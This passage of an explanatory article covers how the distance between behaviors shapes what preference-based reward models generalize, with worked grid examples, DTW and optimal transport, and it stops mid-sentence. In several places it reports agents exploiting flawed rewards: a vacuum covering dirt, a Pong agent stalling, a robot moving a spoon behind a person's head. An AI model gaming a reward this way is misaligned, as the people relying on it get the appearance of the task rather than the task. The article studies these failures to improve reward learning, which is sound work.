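# How the Distance Between Behaviors Shapes What a Reward Learner Generalizes

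## Learning rewards from preferences, and where distance comes in

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to maximize its total reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces the rewards, but for many everyday tasks nobody knows how to write it well. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera registers no more dirt, which it can achieve by covering the dirt up instead of removing it. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with human judgments. A person picks the better of two pieces of behavior, and designers fit a function called a reward model to many such choices. The reward model then supplies the rewards.

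People can judge only a tiny share of what an agent does, so the reward model has to score the rest. It can do this only with a rule, explicit or implicit, for which behaviors count as similar. Such a rule amounts to a distance between behaviors. This distance controls how far each human judgment generalizes, so it can determine the scores of behaviors that nobody judged.

Two papers at the same machine-learning conference in 2011 were among the first in this line of work. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had an expert rank a robot's demonstrations and used the ranking to estimate how good a new behavior would be. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* used preferences to rank the actions open to an agent. A year later, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing the expert short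 runs instead of whole solutions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used deep neural networks to apply the idea to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through, usually along with the actions it takes, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two segments as video clips of one to two seconds each, then chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The person's answer is a preference label.

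To get from labels to numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than reinforcement learning. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The model gives every item i a positive strength π and sets

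P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If λ is the logarithm of π, the odds depend only on the difference λᵢ − λⱼ. Chess ratings work in nearly the same way, converting a gap in Elo points into a chance of winning. One derivation of the formula starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

For reward learning, the total reward of a segment takes the place of λ. Write r for the reward model, which assigns a number to each state and action, and R(σ) for the sum of those numbers over the steps of segment σ. Then

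P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) = exp R(σ¹) / (exp R(σ¹) + exp R(σ²)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ¹) − R(σ²)])).

When two segments have equal total reward, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one total is higher by 1, that segment's chance is 73%, and it increases to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the predictions when the segments are equally long. The labels therefore cannot determine the zero point, so Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned rewards to an average of zero before using them.

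Fitting the model means choosing r so that it predicts the labels well. For each labeled pair, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 0.13 if it was 88%, and 2.13 if it was 12%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss over all labeled pairs, with a tie counting half for each side. People sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

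A label covers a whole segment, but r has to score single steps, so fitting r requires inferring which steps led to the person's preference. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. They add that it gets worse when the two trajectories start in different states, because the person may have preferred one trajectory only for its starting state.

Once r exists, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, with r's predictions as the reward. In the 2017 system, the policy produced new trajectories, people compared segments from them, the reward model trained on the new labels, the policy trained on the updated rewards, and the cycle repeated.

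*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) questions the assumption that people compare sums of reward. It describes two segments in which an agent keeps the same average distance from its goal, but approaches it in one and moves away in the other. A person will prefer the approach, but the summed reward may be the same for both. The paper's preference model therefore adds an estimate of how well the agent will do after the segment ends. Assmus and colleagues also train the policy directly from segment preferences, without a reward model. An earlier alternative to summed reward scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, which assumes that the person knows what the best policy would do. Still, most of the literature assumes the summed-reward version of Bradley-Terry.

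### Few labels, many behaviors

The method is practical only if it needs little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to matching agents trained on the true reward. Seven hundred pairs of clips make at most 47 minutes of video, whereas deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. To teach a car in a driving game to keep level with traffic, they used about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play, or about one comparison for every 3,000 frames.

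Atari games were harder. The team used 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results ranged from better than ordinary reinforcement learning to a failure to get past the first level of Qbert. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still puts the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of comparisons, because the labels have to cover enough of the states and actions that the agent may later reach.

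That last condition is difficult to meet because the policy, as it improves, reaches situations that no early clip contained, and the reward model still scores them. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early labels had captured only part of the goal, and the policy optimized that part to an extreme. Fresh labels during training help, but they also cover only a small fraction of the new behavior.

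A reward model can also generalize from the wrong features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large network working from raw states must learn both which features matter and how much each is worth. In one of the paper's simulated environments, a robot arm's trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers, while the simulated person cares about four features, such as the height of the hand above the table. With few labels, many of the other numbers will happen to correlate with the person's choices. A network that relies on one of them can fit every label and still fail in a new setting.

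### A mug, a laptop and one answer

Bobu and colleagues open with a home robot that brings its owner coffee. On some days the owner wants the mug kept well away from a laptop in case of a spill. On other days the cup holds only a shot of espresso, and the owner wants it near the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear.

A simplified version fits on a small grid. The robot carries the mug from (0,0) to (4,0), and the laptop is at (2,0). At each step the robot can wait or move to a neighboring cell, including diagonally. Here are four ways to make the trip.

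| Trajectory | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the laptop | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (3,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) |
| B: over the laptop, one step late | (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (3,0) | (4,0) |
| C: around the laptop | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,1) | (3,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) |
| D: around the laptop, one step late | (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,1) | (3,0) | (4,0) |

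The owner watches A and C and prefers C. What can anyone infer from that about B and D?

A reward model that kept a separate score for each whole trajectory would raise C's score, lower A's, and still predict a fifty-fifty choice between B and D. Most people would guess, probably correctly, that the owner prefers D to B. That guess assumes that the owner chose because of the laptop and doesn't mind a delay of one step, though the owner expressed neither judgment. An owner about to run for a train might care a good deal about the delay. Whether the learner treats B like A, and D like C, depends on the distance it uses, and common distances give different results.

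### What a distance is

A behavioral distance is any number that measures how different two behaviors are. It is a metric if it is the same in both directions, is zero only when the two items are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third item is never shorter than going directly. A pseudometric relaxes the second condition. It can be zero for two different items, in which case it merges them, treating them as the same. For instance, a distance that depends only on which cells the robot visited is a pseudometric that merges A with B. Merging is useful if nobody cares about the difference between the items, but harmful otherwise.

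Wilson and colleagues built a distance between trajectories into their method. They matched two trajectories step by step and summed the distances between their states and between their actions. They modeled the expert as tending to prefer whichever trajectory is closer to a target behavior that the learner cannot observe. Wirth and colleagues object that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains and requires a lot of knowledge about the task.

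One way around the difficulty is to compute distance from an embedding instead of the raw states. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a program computes from a behavior so that the distance between two vectors can stand for the distance between the two behaviors. Bobu and colleagues train an embedding from people's answers about which trajectories are alike, and use the squared straight-line distance between vectors. Squared distance is not strictly a metric, because it can break the triangle inequality. For example, vectors at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbors but 4 from end to end, which is more than 1 + 1. Squaring doesn't change which pairs are closer than others, though, and many methods need only that order.

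A kernel turns the distance d between two items into a similarity score, which is highest when the items are identical and falls as d grows. A common choice is exp(−d²/2h²), where h, the bandwidth, sets how fast the score falls. The score is 1 at distance zero, about 0.61 at distance h, and about 0.01 at distance 3h. With a wide bandwidth, one label about A and C strongly influences trajectories some way off, while with a narrow one it has little influence beyond A and C.

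A neural reward model like the one Christiano and colleagues used has an implicit measure of distance between behaviors, though it contains no distance formula, because behaviors that the network represents by nearly the same internal vector will receive nearly the same reward.

Designers use distances at four points in reward learning. The most direct use is to spread labels. Luu and colleagues start from 10 labeled pairs of clips and assign preferences to thousands of unlabeled pairs by how closely the clips match in an embedding. In a model of human choice, a distance can identify near-duplicates, so that adding a near-copy of A to a menu of A and C does not count as adding a wholly new option. A distance can also help choose which pairs to ask the expert about. Wilson and colleagues favored pairs of runs that lay far apart, partly because experts find similar runs hard to judge. Finally,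 a distance can be used to reward novelty. Akrour and colleagues chose the robot's next demonstration by its estimated quality plus a bonus for differing from the demonstrations the expert had already ranked.

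## How a distance becomes a rule for generalizing

A reward learner can score trips B and D from the owner's preference for C over A only if it assumes some relation between the rewards of different behaviors. Most methods assume that behaviors a short distance apart have nearly equal rewards.

### The smoothness condition

The exact form of this assumption is the Lipschitz condition. For any two behaviors x and y at distance d(x, y),

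|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y),

where R is total reward and K is a positive constant. The smaller K is, the more slowly reward can change. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, assume that every annotator's true reward obeys this condition, with distance taken between vectors that represent, for instance, a chatbot's answers. Fairness research uses the same inequality as a principle for treating similar people similarly.

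Combined with the Bradley-Terry formula, the condition limits what a reward model can predict. If K = 1, two behaviors at distance 0.1 can differ in reward by at most 0.1, so the model can't predict more than about a 52% chance that either is preferred. The limit rises with distance, and at distance zero it is 50%, whatever K is. If the distance between A and B is zero, an owner in a hurry could choose A over B a thousand times, and the model would still predict a 50% chance of either choice.

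The condition tightly limits rewards only for nearby behaviors. If a behavior has reward 2 and K = 1, a second behavior at distance 0.5 has a reward between 1.5 and 2.5, but one at distance 4 could have any reward from −2 to 6. The learner still has to choose a number within those bounds.

A designer can always impose the condition on a model, but people's values may not satisfy it. For example, A and C differ in only one cell at one moment, but the owner may care more about that cell than about the rest of the trip.

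### Weighting labels by similarity

Kernel methods choose a number by averaging. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. They first reduce each trajectory to a few features, such as speed, and compute a kernel from the distance between feature vectors. Next they find the most probable rewards for the trajectories that people compared, balancing fit to the answers against the smoothness that the kernel demands. The predicted reward of a new trajectory is then

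k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ f.

Here f lists the fitted rewards, k\* lists the new trajectory's similarity to each compared trajectory, and K is the matrix of similarities among the compared trajectories (not the constant K above). Multiplying by the inverse of K keeps near-duplicate trajectories from counting twice.

With a single label, C over A, and a reward that averages zero before any labels arrive, the prediction for a new behavior x simplifies to

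c · [k(x, C) − k(x, A)],

where c is a positive number that depends on the fit. A behavior gains reward if it is closer to C than to A, loses reward if it is closer to A, and stays at zero if it is equally far from both. The model will therefore predict that the owner prefers D to B whenever k(D, C) + k(B, A) is greater than k(D, A) + k(B, C).

With the kernel exp(−d²/2h²), the weight that a label about C carries for another behavior depends heavily on the bandwidth h.

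| Distance from the labeled behavior | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 4 | under 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |

A wider bandwidth doesn't always make a label more useful. Suppose x lies at distance 1 from C and 4 from A. Its predicted reward is 0.61c with h = 1 and 0.75c with h = 2, but only about 0.02c with h = 20, because C and A are nearly indistinguishable at that bandwidth.

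The kernel depends only on the ratio d/h, so doubling the bandwidth has the same effect as halving every distance. The units of a feature therefore matter. Two golf shots whose angles differ by one degree have a similarity of 0.61 if the designer measures angles in degrees and sets h = 1, but 0.9998 if the designer uses radians with the same h. Before the learner sees any labels, the typical reward gap between two close behaviors is about d/h, so 1/h acts much like the constant K in the smoothness condition, although it sets the typical gap and not a strict limit.

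Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on ten people, who taught a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot did not know. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, which served as the two features. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out answers, compared with 62% for a reward linear in the same features. On average, people rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4. A linear reward always peaks at an edge of the range, so it cannot single out a target in the middle. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only five test questions per person, but the ratings also favored the Gaussian process.

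The method still depends on hand-designed features. Bıyık and colleagues think using the raw trajectory is often unrealistic because it has too many dimensions. The designer's choice of features therefore determines much of the distance before anyone answers a question. In the golf task, two shots with the same speed and angle count as the same behavior, even if one narrowly misses a bystander.

### Over-merging and over-splitting

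A distance can fail by placing behaviors close together when people value them differently (over-merging) or far apart when people value them alike (over-splitting).

A learner that splits behaviors too finely wastes labels. If it treats A and B as unrelated, a label comparing A with C doesn't help it compare B with D, so it needs another label. Each irrelevant yes-or-no detail doubles the number of groups that need their own labels. Ten such details make 1,024 groups, more than the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues needed for their simulated robots. In a Gaussian process like the one above, a behavior far from every label also gets a reward near zero, so a slight variant of something people hated can outscore the original because nobody has judged the variant.

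More labels can repair over-splitting, though this takes extra labeling work. They repair over-merging only if the model can still tell the behaviors apart. If the distance between two behaviors is small but positive, enough consistent answers will separate their rewards, and a narrower bandwidth will separate them sooner. If the distance is zero, neither helps, because zero divided by any bandwidth is still zero. The designer may not notice the problem, because when the model has merged two different behaviors, the resulting conflicts in people's answers look just like careless labeling.

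Over-splitting is therefore usually the safer mistake when labels are plentiful. When labels are scarce, a learner has to merge some behaviors, because it cannot generalize at all if it splits everything.

### The distance inside a neural network

In a neural reward model, the distance is implicit in the network's internal vectors. Such a model typically turns a behavior z into a vector φ(z) and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one label does to such a model. Holding the vectors fixed, a small training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the reward of any other answer z by

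η · p · φ(z) · [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)],

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. This has the same shape as the Gaussian process formula for one label, with the overlap of two vectors in place of the kernel. In practice the vectors also change during training, but the experiments of Razin and colleagues, which trained the whole network, matched the predictions. The implied distance thus depends on whatever shapes the vectors.

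A network cannot separate behaviors that look identical in its inputs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model trained for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. When the model's inputs included the food, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Removing the food from the inputs reduced success to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward without observing the food succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task was still feasible and the failure came from the reward model, which could not tell full spoons from empty ones.

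The reward model's architecture also affects how it generalizes. The usual practice is to sum per-step scores, and on the grid this makes the owner's answer about A and C apply fully to B and D. Let r(2,0) be the score of the laptop's cell and r(2,1) the score of the cell beside it. A and C share every other cell, so R(C) − R(A) = r(2,1) − r(2,0), and R(D) − R(B) is the same. Summing also gives the same total to behaviors that consist of the same steps in a different order. If the score depends only on the cell, bringing the mug to the owner and carrying it away along the same route get the same total, whatever labels the model is trained on.

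A small change in how a model computes the reward can matter as much. Razin and colleagues compared the design above with an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more probable it has become under the language model since training began. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same data, in which the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both were 100% accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the first kind stayed at 100%, while the implicit kind fell to about 2%. The implicit kind's updates depend on the particular words, so it treated answers with the same meaning as unrelated or even opposed. When the subject changed instead of the wording, such as from general chat to math or code, the implicit kind did as well as the first kind or better.

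In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) deliberately changed the implied distance. They argue that people judge outcomes, but a model that scores each step on its own has no information about what the step leads to. They therefore also trained the network to predict the next state's vector from the current state and action. This task needs no labels and can use all of the agent's experience. It is meant to give similar vectors to actions with similar outcomes, so that a label about one carries over to the other.

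They added this task to PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm, and compared the results over 10 random seeds, using a program to label the preferences. Scores are percentages of the return earned by an agent trained on the true reward. With 50 labels on a simulated walking robot, two versions of the method reached 66% and 62%, compared with 21% for plain PEBBLE. On a running robot they reached 63% and 70%, compared with 35%. With 500 labels, plain PEBBLE reached 74% on the walking robot and 86% on the running robot, so the abstract's claim that 50 labels match 500 is somewhat overstated. The abstract also gives 83% for a four-legged robot with 50 labels, but the results table lists 65% and 31% for the two versions and 83% for a competing method.

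A control experiment supports this explanation. A different extra task, based on altering camera images, helped the walker with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50 (5.6% against 5.5%), while learning the dynamics helped with both. In object-manipulation tasks, however, where successive states look much alike, one version of dynamics learning often gave every state the same vector. This makes prediction trivial, but it also puts all behaviors at distance zero, which is the most extreme over-merging possible. The other version, which had to pick the true next state from several candidates, was more robust.

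Data augmentation shapes the distance by adding altered copies of labeled examples. *SURF* (2022), which also uses pseudo-labels, crops labeled segments to shorter pieces and keeps the original label, assuming that the pieces rank the same way as the whole segments. This often holds for walking, where any second resembles the next, but fails when a single moment determines which behavior is better. If the crops of A and C keep only times 0 and 1, they are identical, but the label still ranks one above the other.

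Finally, most reward models for language start from a pretrained language model and inherit its vectors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with identical preference data and settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based models, which favored words about relationships. During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third and then stopped closing.

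Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma, though models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. They measured scores, not distances between vectors, and part of the gap may be a leftover starting bias, since it was widest early on. Still, if the same labels act through different vectors, they should generalize differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, even when compared only with models trained on the same preference data.

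### When the labels fit but the distance is wrong

Tien and colleagues also showed that a reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still generalize badly. In their three simulated tasks, a robot reaches for a target, feeds a person, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 52,326 preferences from the true reward and gave the model all the information it needed to recover that reward.

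| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so policy training was not to blame. In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon toward the mouth also moves it toward the back of the head. The model learned the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

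In both cases the implied distance worked well among the behaviors in the training data and failed on other behaviors. A held-out test drawn from the same data cannot detect this failure, and Tien and colleagues found that accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. When they added noise to the preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

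Changing the inputs often helped more than adding labels. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and velocities, which have no bearing on the true reward, greatly improved the policy. In the scratching task, adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched helped, while more data and a larger network did not. That input put successful and failed attempts far apart. These experiments are a hard test, however, because all the labels were collected before the policy was trained, as in the Pong test by Christiano and colleagues.

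Later work found similar failures elsewhere. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), researchers have mostly studied the problem in language models as a bias toward long answers or particular formats. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which a reward model had to learn to pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained on sets with four fruits, for example, can succeed by learning to pick whatever isn't a fruit. Such models often did no better than chance on other categories.

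In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. They deliberately gave the larger cube the same color throughout each task's training data. On the pulling task, a standard reward model working from images ranked every test pair correctly before the colors were swapped, but only 5% of pairs afterward. It had treated large and small cubes of one color as too similar, and large cubes of different colors as too different. In a version without images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved standard models. Adding comparisons can't separate size from color if the two always coincide.

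One remedy is to attach a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". The method converts the sentence into a vector, splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the sentence's vector and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the preference by the first part. Differences in size then count toward the reward, while differences in color mostly do not. When the model was given images and trained on four tasks together, its accuracy after the color swap was at least 96% on every task, compared with 53% to 87% for a standard model trained on the same tasks. The gains without images were smaller, and on the pulling task the method did slightly worse than the standard model. A program supplied the reasons in these tests and always named the right feature, which people may do less reliably.

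## Comparing trajectories step by step, by time warping and by optimal transport

A designer can write the distance down as a formula instead of leaving it to a neural network. Three formulas are common for whole trajectories. All three start from a distance between single states, which on the mug grid can be the straight-line distance between cells. They differ in which states of one trajectory they compare with which states of the other.

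### Comparing the same moments

The simplest formula compares the two states at each time step and adds up the distances:

d(x, y) = ‖x₀ − y₀‖ + ‖x₁ − y₁‖ + … + ‖x_T − y_T‖.

A and C occupy the same cell except at time 2, when they are one cell apart, so their distance is 1. A and B are one cell apart at times 1 to 4, so their distance is 4. By this measure, the trip over the laptop is closer to the trip around it than to the same trip one step late. A longer table makes this worse. If the goal were eight cells away, the delay would count as 8 and the detour still as 1.

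This changes what the model learns from the owner's single answer. D, the late trip around the laptop, is closer to A (distance 4.41) than to C (4.83), so the Gaussian process formula for one label lowers D's reward, even though D avoids the laptop just as C does. With h = 2, B loses slightly more, so the model still predicts that the owner prefers D to B, but the reward gap between them is only 6% of the gap between C and A. With h = 5, the model predicts by a tiny margin that the owner prefers B.

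The result also depends on units. Suppose the designer weights sideways distance w times as heavily as forward distance. The distance between A and C becomes w, while the distance between A and B stays at 4, so any w above 4 reverses the order. Recording forward movement in decimeters and sideways movement in centimeters would do this, since it makes w equal to 10. Choosing w means judging how much a detour matters compared with a delay. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation removes the units, but then a coordinate that varies little counts heavily, even if nobody cares about it.

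Wilson and colleagues had to make the same kind of choice for their step-by-step distance. In one of their four tasks, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the distance combines the two into one number.

They turn closeness to the expert's target behavior into a choice probability. If dᵢ is the average distance of run i from the target policy's runs with the same starting state, the expert prefers run i to run j with probability

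Φ([dⱼ − dᵢ] / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the answers are. The learner works backwards from the answers to the target policy. It succeeded in all four tasks, and 25 randomly chosen questions were enough to teach a two-link robot to swing up into a handstand. However, the expert in these tests was a program that compared runs using the same distance the learner assumed. The results therefore show that the inference works if the distance is right, but they are no evidence that people judge closeness this way.

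Comparing the same moments is most reasonable for short runs from a common start, as in most of these tests, because the runs have little time to get out of sync. It can also work when the alternatives are very different. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, studied which simulated agents 150 participants would copy in a gridworld. They scored the similarity of two paths as exp(−average step distance), which would give A a similarity of 0.85 to C and 0.51 to B. When participants could not see where the valuable items were, 63 of 72 took a path more similar to the one taken by the agent who shared their reward function. The agents were heading for different items, so a short pause would rarely have changed which agent's path a participant's path resembled more.

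### Letting one trajectory wait: dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches two sequences in order but allows one step in either sequence to match several consecutive steps in the other. The usual reference is a 1978 paper by Sakoe and Chiba on recognizing spoken words, which people say at different speeds.

*The DOPE Distance is SIC* (2022) defines dynamic time warping (DTW) through warping paths, which are lists of matched pairs of states. A path starts with the two first states and ends with the two last ones, and each move advances one step in one sequence or in both. DTW is the smallest total distance between matched states over all such paths. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) points out that if a path advances in both sequences at every move, its total is the step-by-step distance. DTW therefore never exceeds that distance for trajectories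 of equal length.

A computer does not have to try every path. Let M(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching x up to time i with y up to time j. Then

M(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + min{ M(i−1, j), M(i, j−1), M(i−1, j−1) }.

Filling in a table from the top left gives the answer in the bottom right corner. For A and B the table is:

| | B0: (0,0) | B1: (0,0) | B2: (1,0) | B3: (2,0) | B4: (3,0) | B5: (4,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
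| A0: (0,0) | **0** | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| A1: (1,0) | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A2: (2,0) | 3 | 3 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 |
| A3: (3,0) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| A4: (4,0) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **0** |
| A5: (4,0) | 14 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 | **0** |

The entry in row A2 and column B4 is 1, because the cells (2,0) and (3,0) are one apart and the smallest of the three earlier entries is 0. The bold zeros mark the best path. It matches A's first state with B's first two, and B's last state with A's last two, so the distance between A and B is 0.

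The distance between A and C is 1, because the cell (2,1) has to match a cell of A and every cell of A is at least 1 away from it. C and D are at distance 0, like A and B. The owner's answer about A and C now carries over to B and D in full.

DTW achieves this by ignoring waiting, which can affect the reward. A is at the goal at times 4 and 5, but B is there only at time 5. If the true reward is 1 for every step at the goal, A earns 2 and B earns 1. Their DTW distance is zero, so no constant K satisfies the smoothness condition. The owner who has to catch a train has roughly this kind of reward.

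DTW also breaks the triangle inequality. Let E be a trip that stops one cell short of the goal: (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (3,0), (3,0). B ends with one step at the goal, so its distance from E is 1. A ends with two, and each adds 1, so its distance from E is 2. But DTW puts A and B at distance 0, so the distances from E to B and from B to A add up to only 1, less than the direct distance from E to A. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* shows the same failure with the sequences (1), (1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). DTW is therefore not even a pseudometric, as *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) notes.

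This is a problem for kernel methods. With h = 1, the kernel gives A and B a similarity of 1, which in a Gaussian process means their rewards are always equal. Yet it gives E a similarity of 0.61 to B and 0.14 to A. No probability distribution over rewards can have all three correlations, so a designer can't simply put DTW into the Gaussian process described earlier.

How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) found violations in 20% of triples of random walks, or 15% when time warping used squared differences, but none in white noise. It also cites an earlier search that found none in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. A robot's position, like a random walk, builds on its previous value, so trajectories may be among the worse cases.

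### Ignoring order: optimal transport

Optimal transport ignores the order of the states. It treats each trajectory as a collection of states with equal weight on every time step, and finds the cheapest way to turn one collection into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. In symbols,

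OT(x, y) = min over μ of Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ · c(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here c is the ground cost of moving one unit of weight between two states, and μᵢⱼ is the weight that the plan moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. If x has n states and y has m, the plan must move a total weight of 1/n out of each state in x and 1/m into each state in y, so each row of μ adds up to 1/n and each column to 1/m.

A and B visit the same cells, but A spends its extra step at the goal and B spends it at the start. The optimal plan moves one-sixth of the weight by four cells, so the distance is 4/6, or 0.67. For A and C, it moves one-sixth of the weight by one cell, so the distance is 0.17. Unlike the DTW distance, the optimal transport distance depends on how long a trajectory stays in each place, but not on when it is there. A reversed copy of A, running from the owner to the starting point, spends the same number of steps in each cell, so its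 distance from A is 0.

| Pair | Step by step | DTW | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| A and D | 4.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 4.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C and D | 4.83 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A and A backwards | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Optimal transport averages over the six steps, while the other two distances sum over them. If the designer lowers the bandwidth from h = 2 to h = 1/3 to account for this, the predicted gap between D and B is 25% of the gap between C and A, compared with 6% for the step-by-step distance and 100% for DTW.

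Optimal transport ignores the order of states, but this discards nothing that the usual reward model depends on, because that model adds up scores for single states. The owner waiting for the mug does care about order, though. If the scores of two states differ by at most K times the distance between them, the total rewards of two trajectories with n states each differ by at most n · K · OT(x, y), and some reward of this kind reaches that limit. This follows from Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Zhu and colleagues describe. For example, if each state's score is its number of cells from the start, K is 1, A earns 14 and B earns 10, and the difference of 4 matches the limit of 6 × 0.67.

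When the ground cost is a metric, this distance is a metric between distributions of states. Between trajectories it is only a pseudometric, because different trajectories can have the same distribution of states. The ground cost brings back the problem of units, and Zhu and colleagues stress that it is a modeling choice and determines what counts as a good match. Many of the imitation studies below use the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so on the raw grid coordinates the distance between (1,0) and (4,0) would be zero.

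Exact optimal transport is slow for long trajectories because the computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of states. Most researchers therefore add a term that favors spreading the weight over several matches, so that Sinkhorn's algorithm can solve the problem quickly. With this term, a trajectory's computed distance to itself is generally no longer zero. Optimal transport can also match whole segments instead of single states, and Luu and colleagues use it this way to spread preference labels.

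### Order and timing in imitation experiments

Most of the evidence on how these distances behave comes from imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates a task instead of comparing behaviors. The distance from the demonstration serves directly as a penalty, so any flaw in the distance carries over to the reward.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, compute the cheapest plan μ between a trajectory and the demonstration, and give the state at time t the reward

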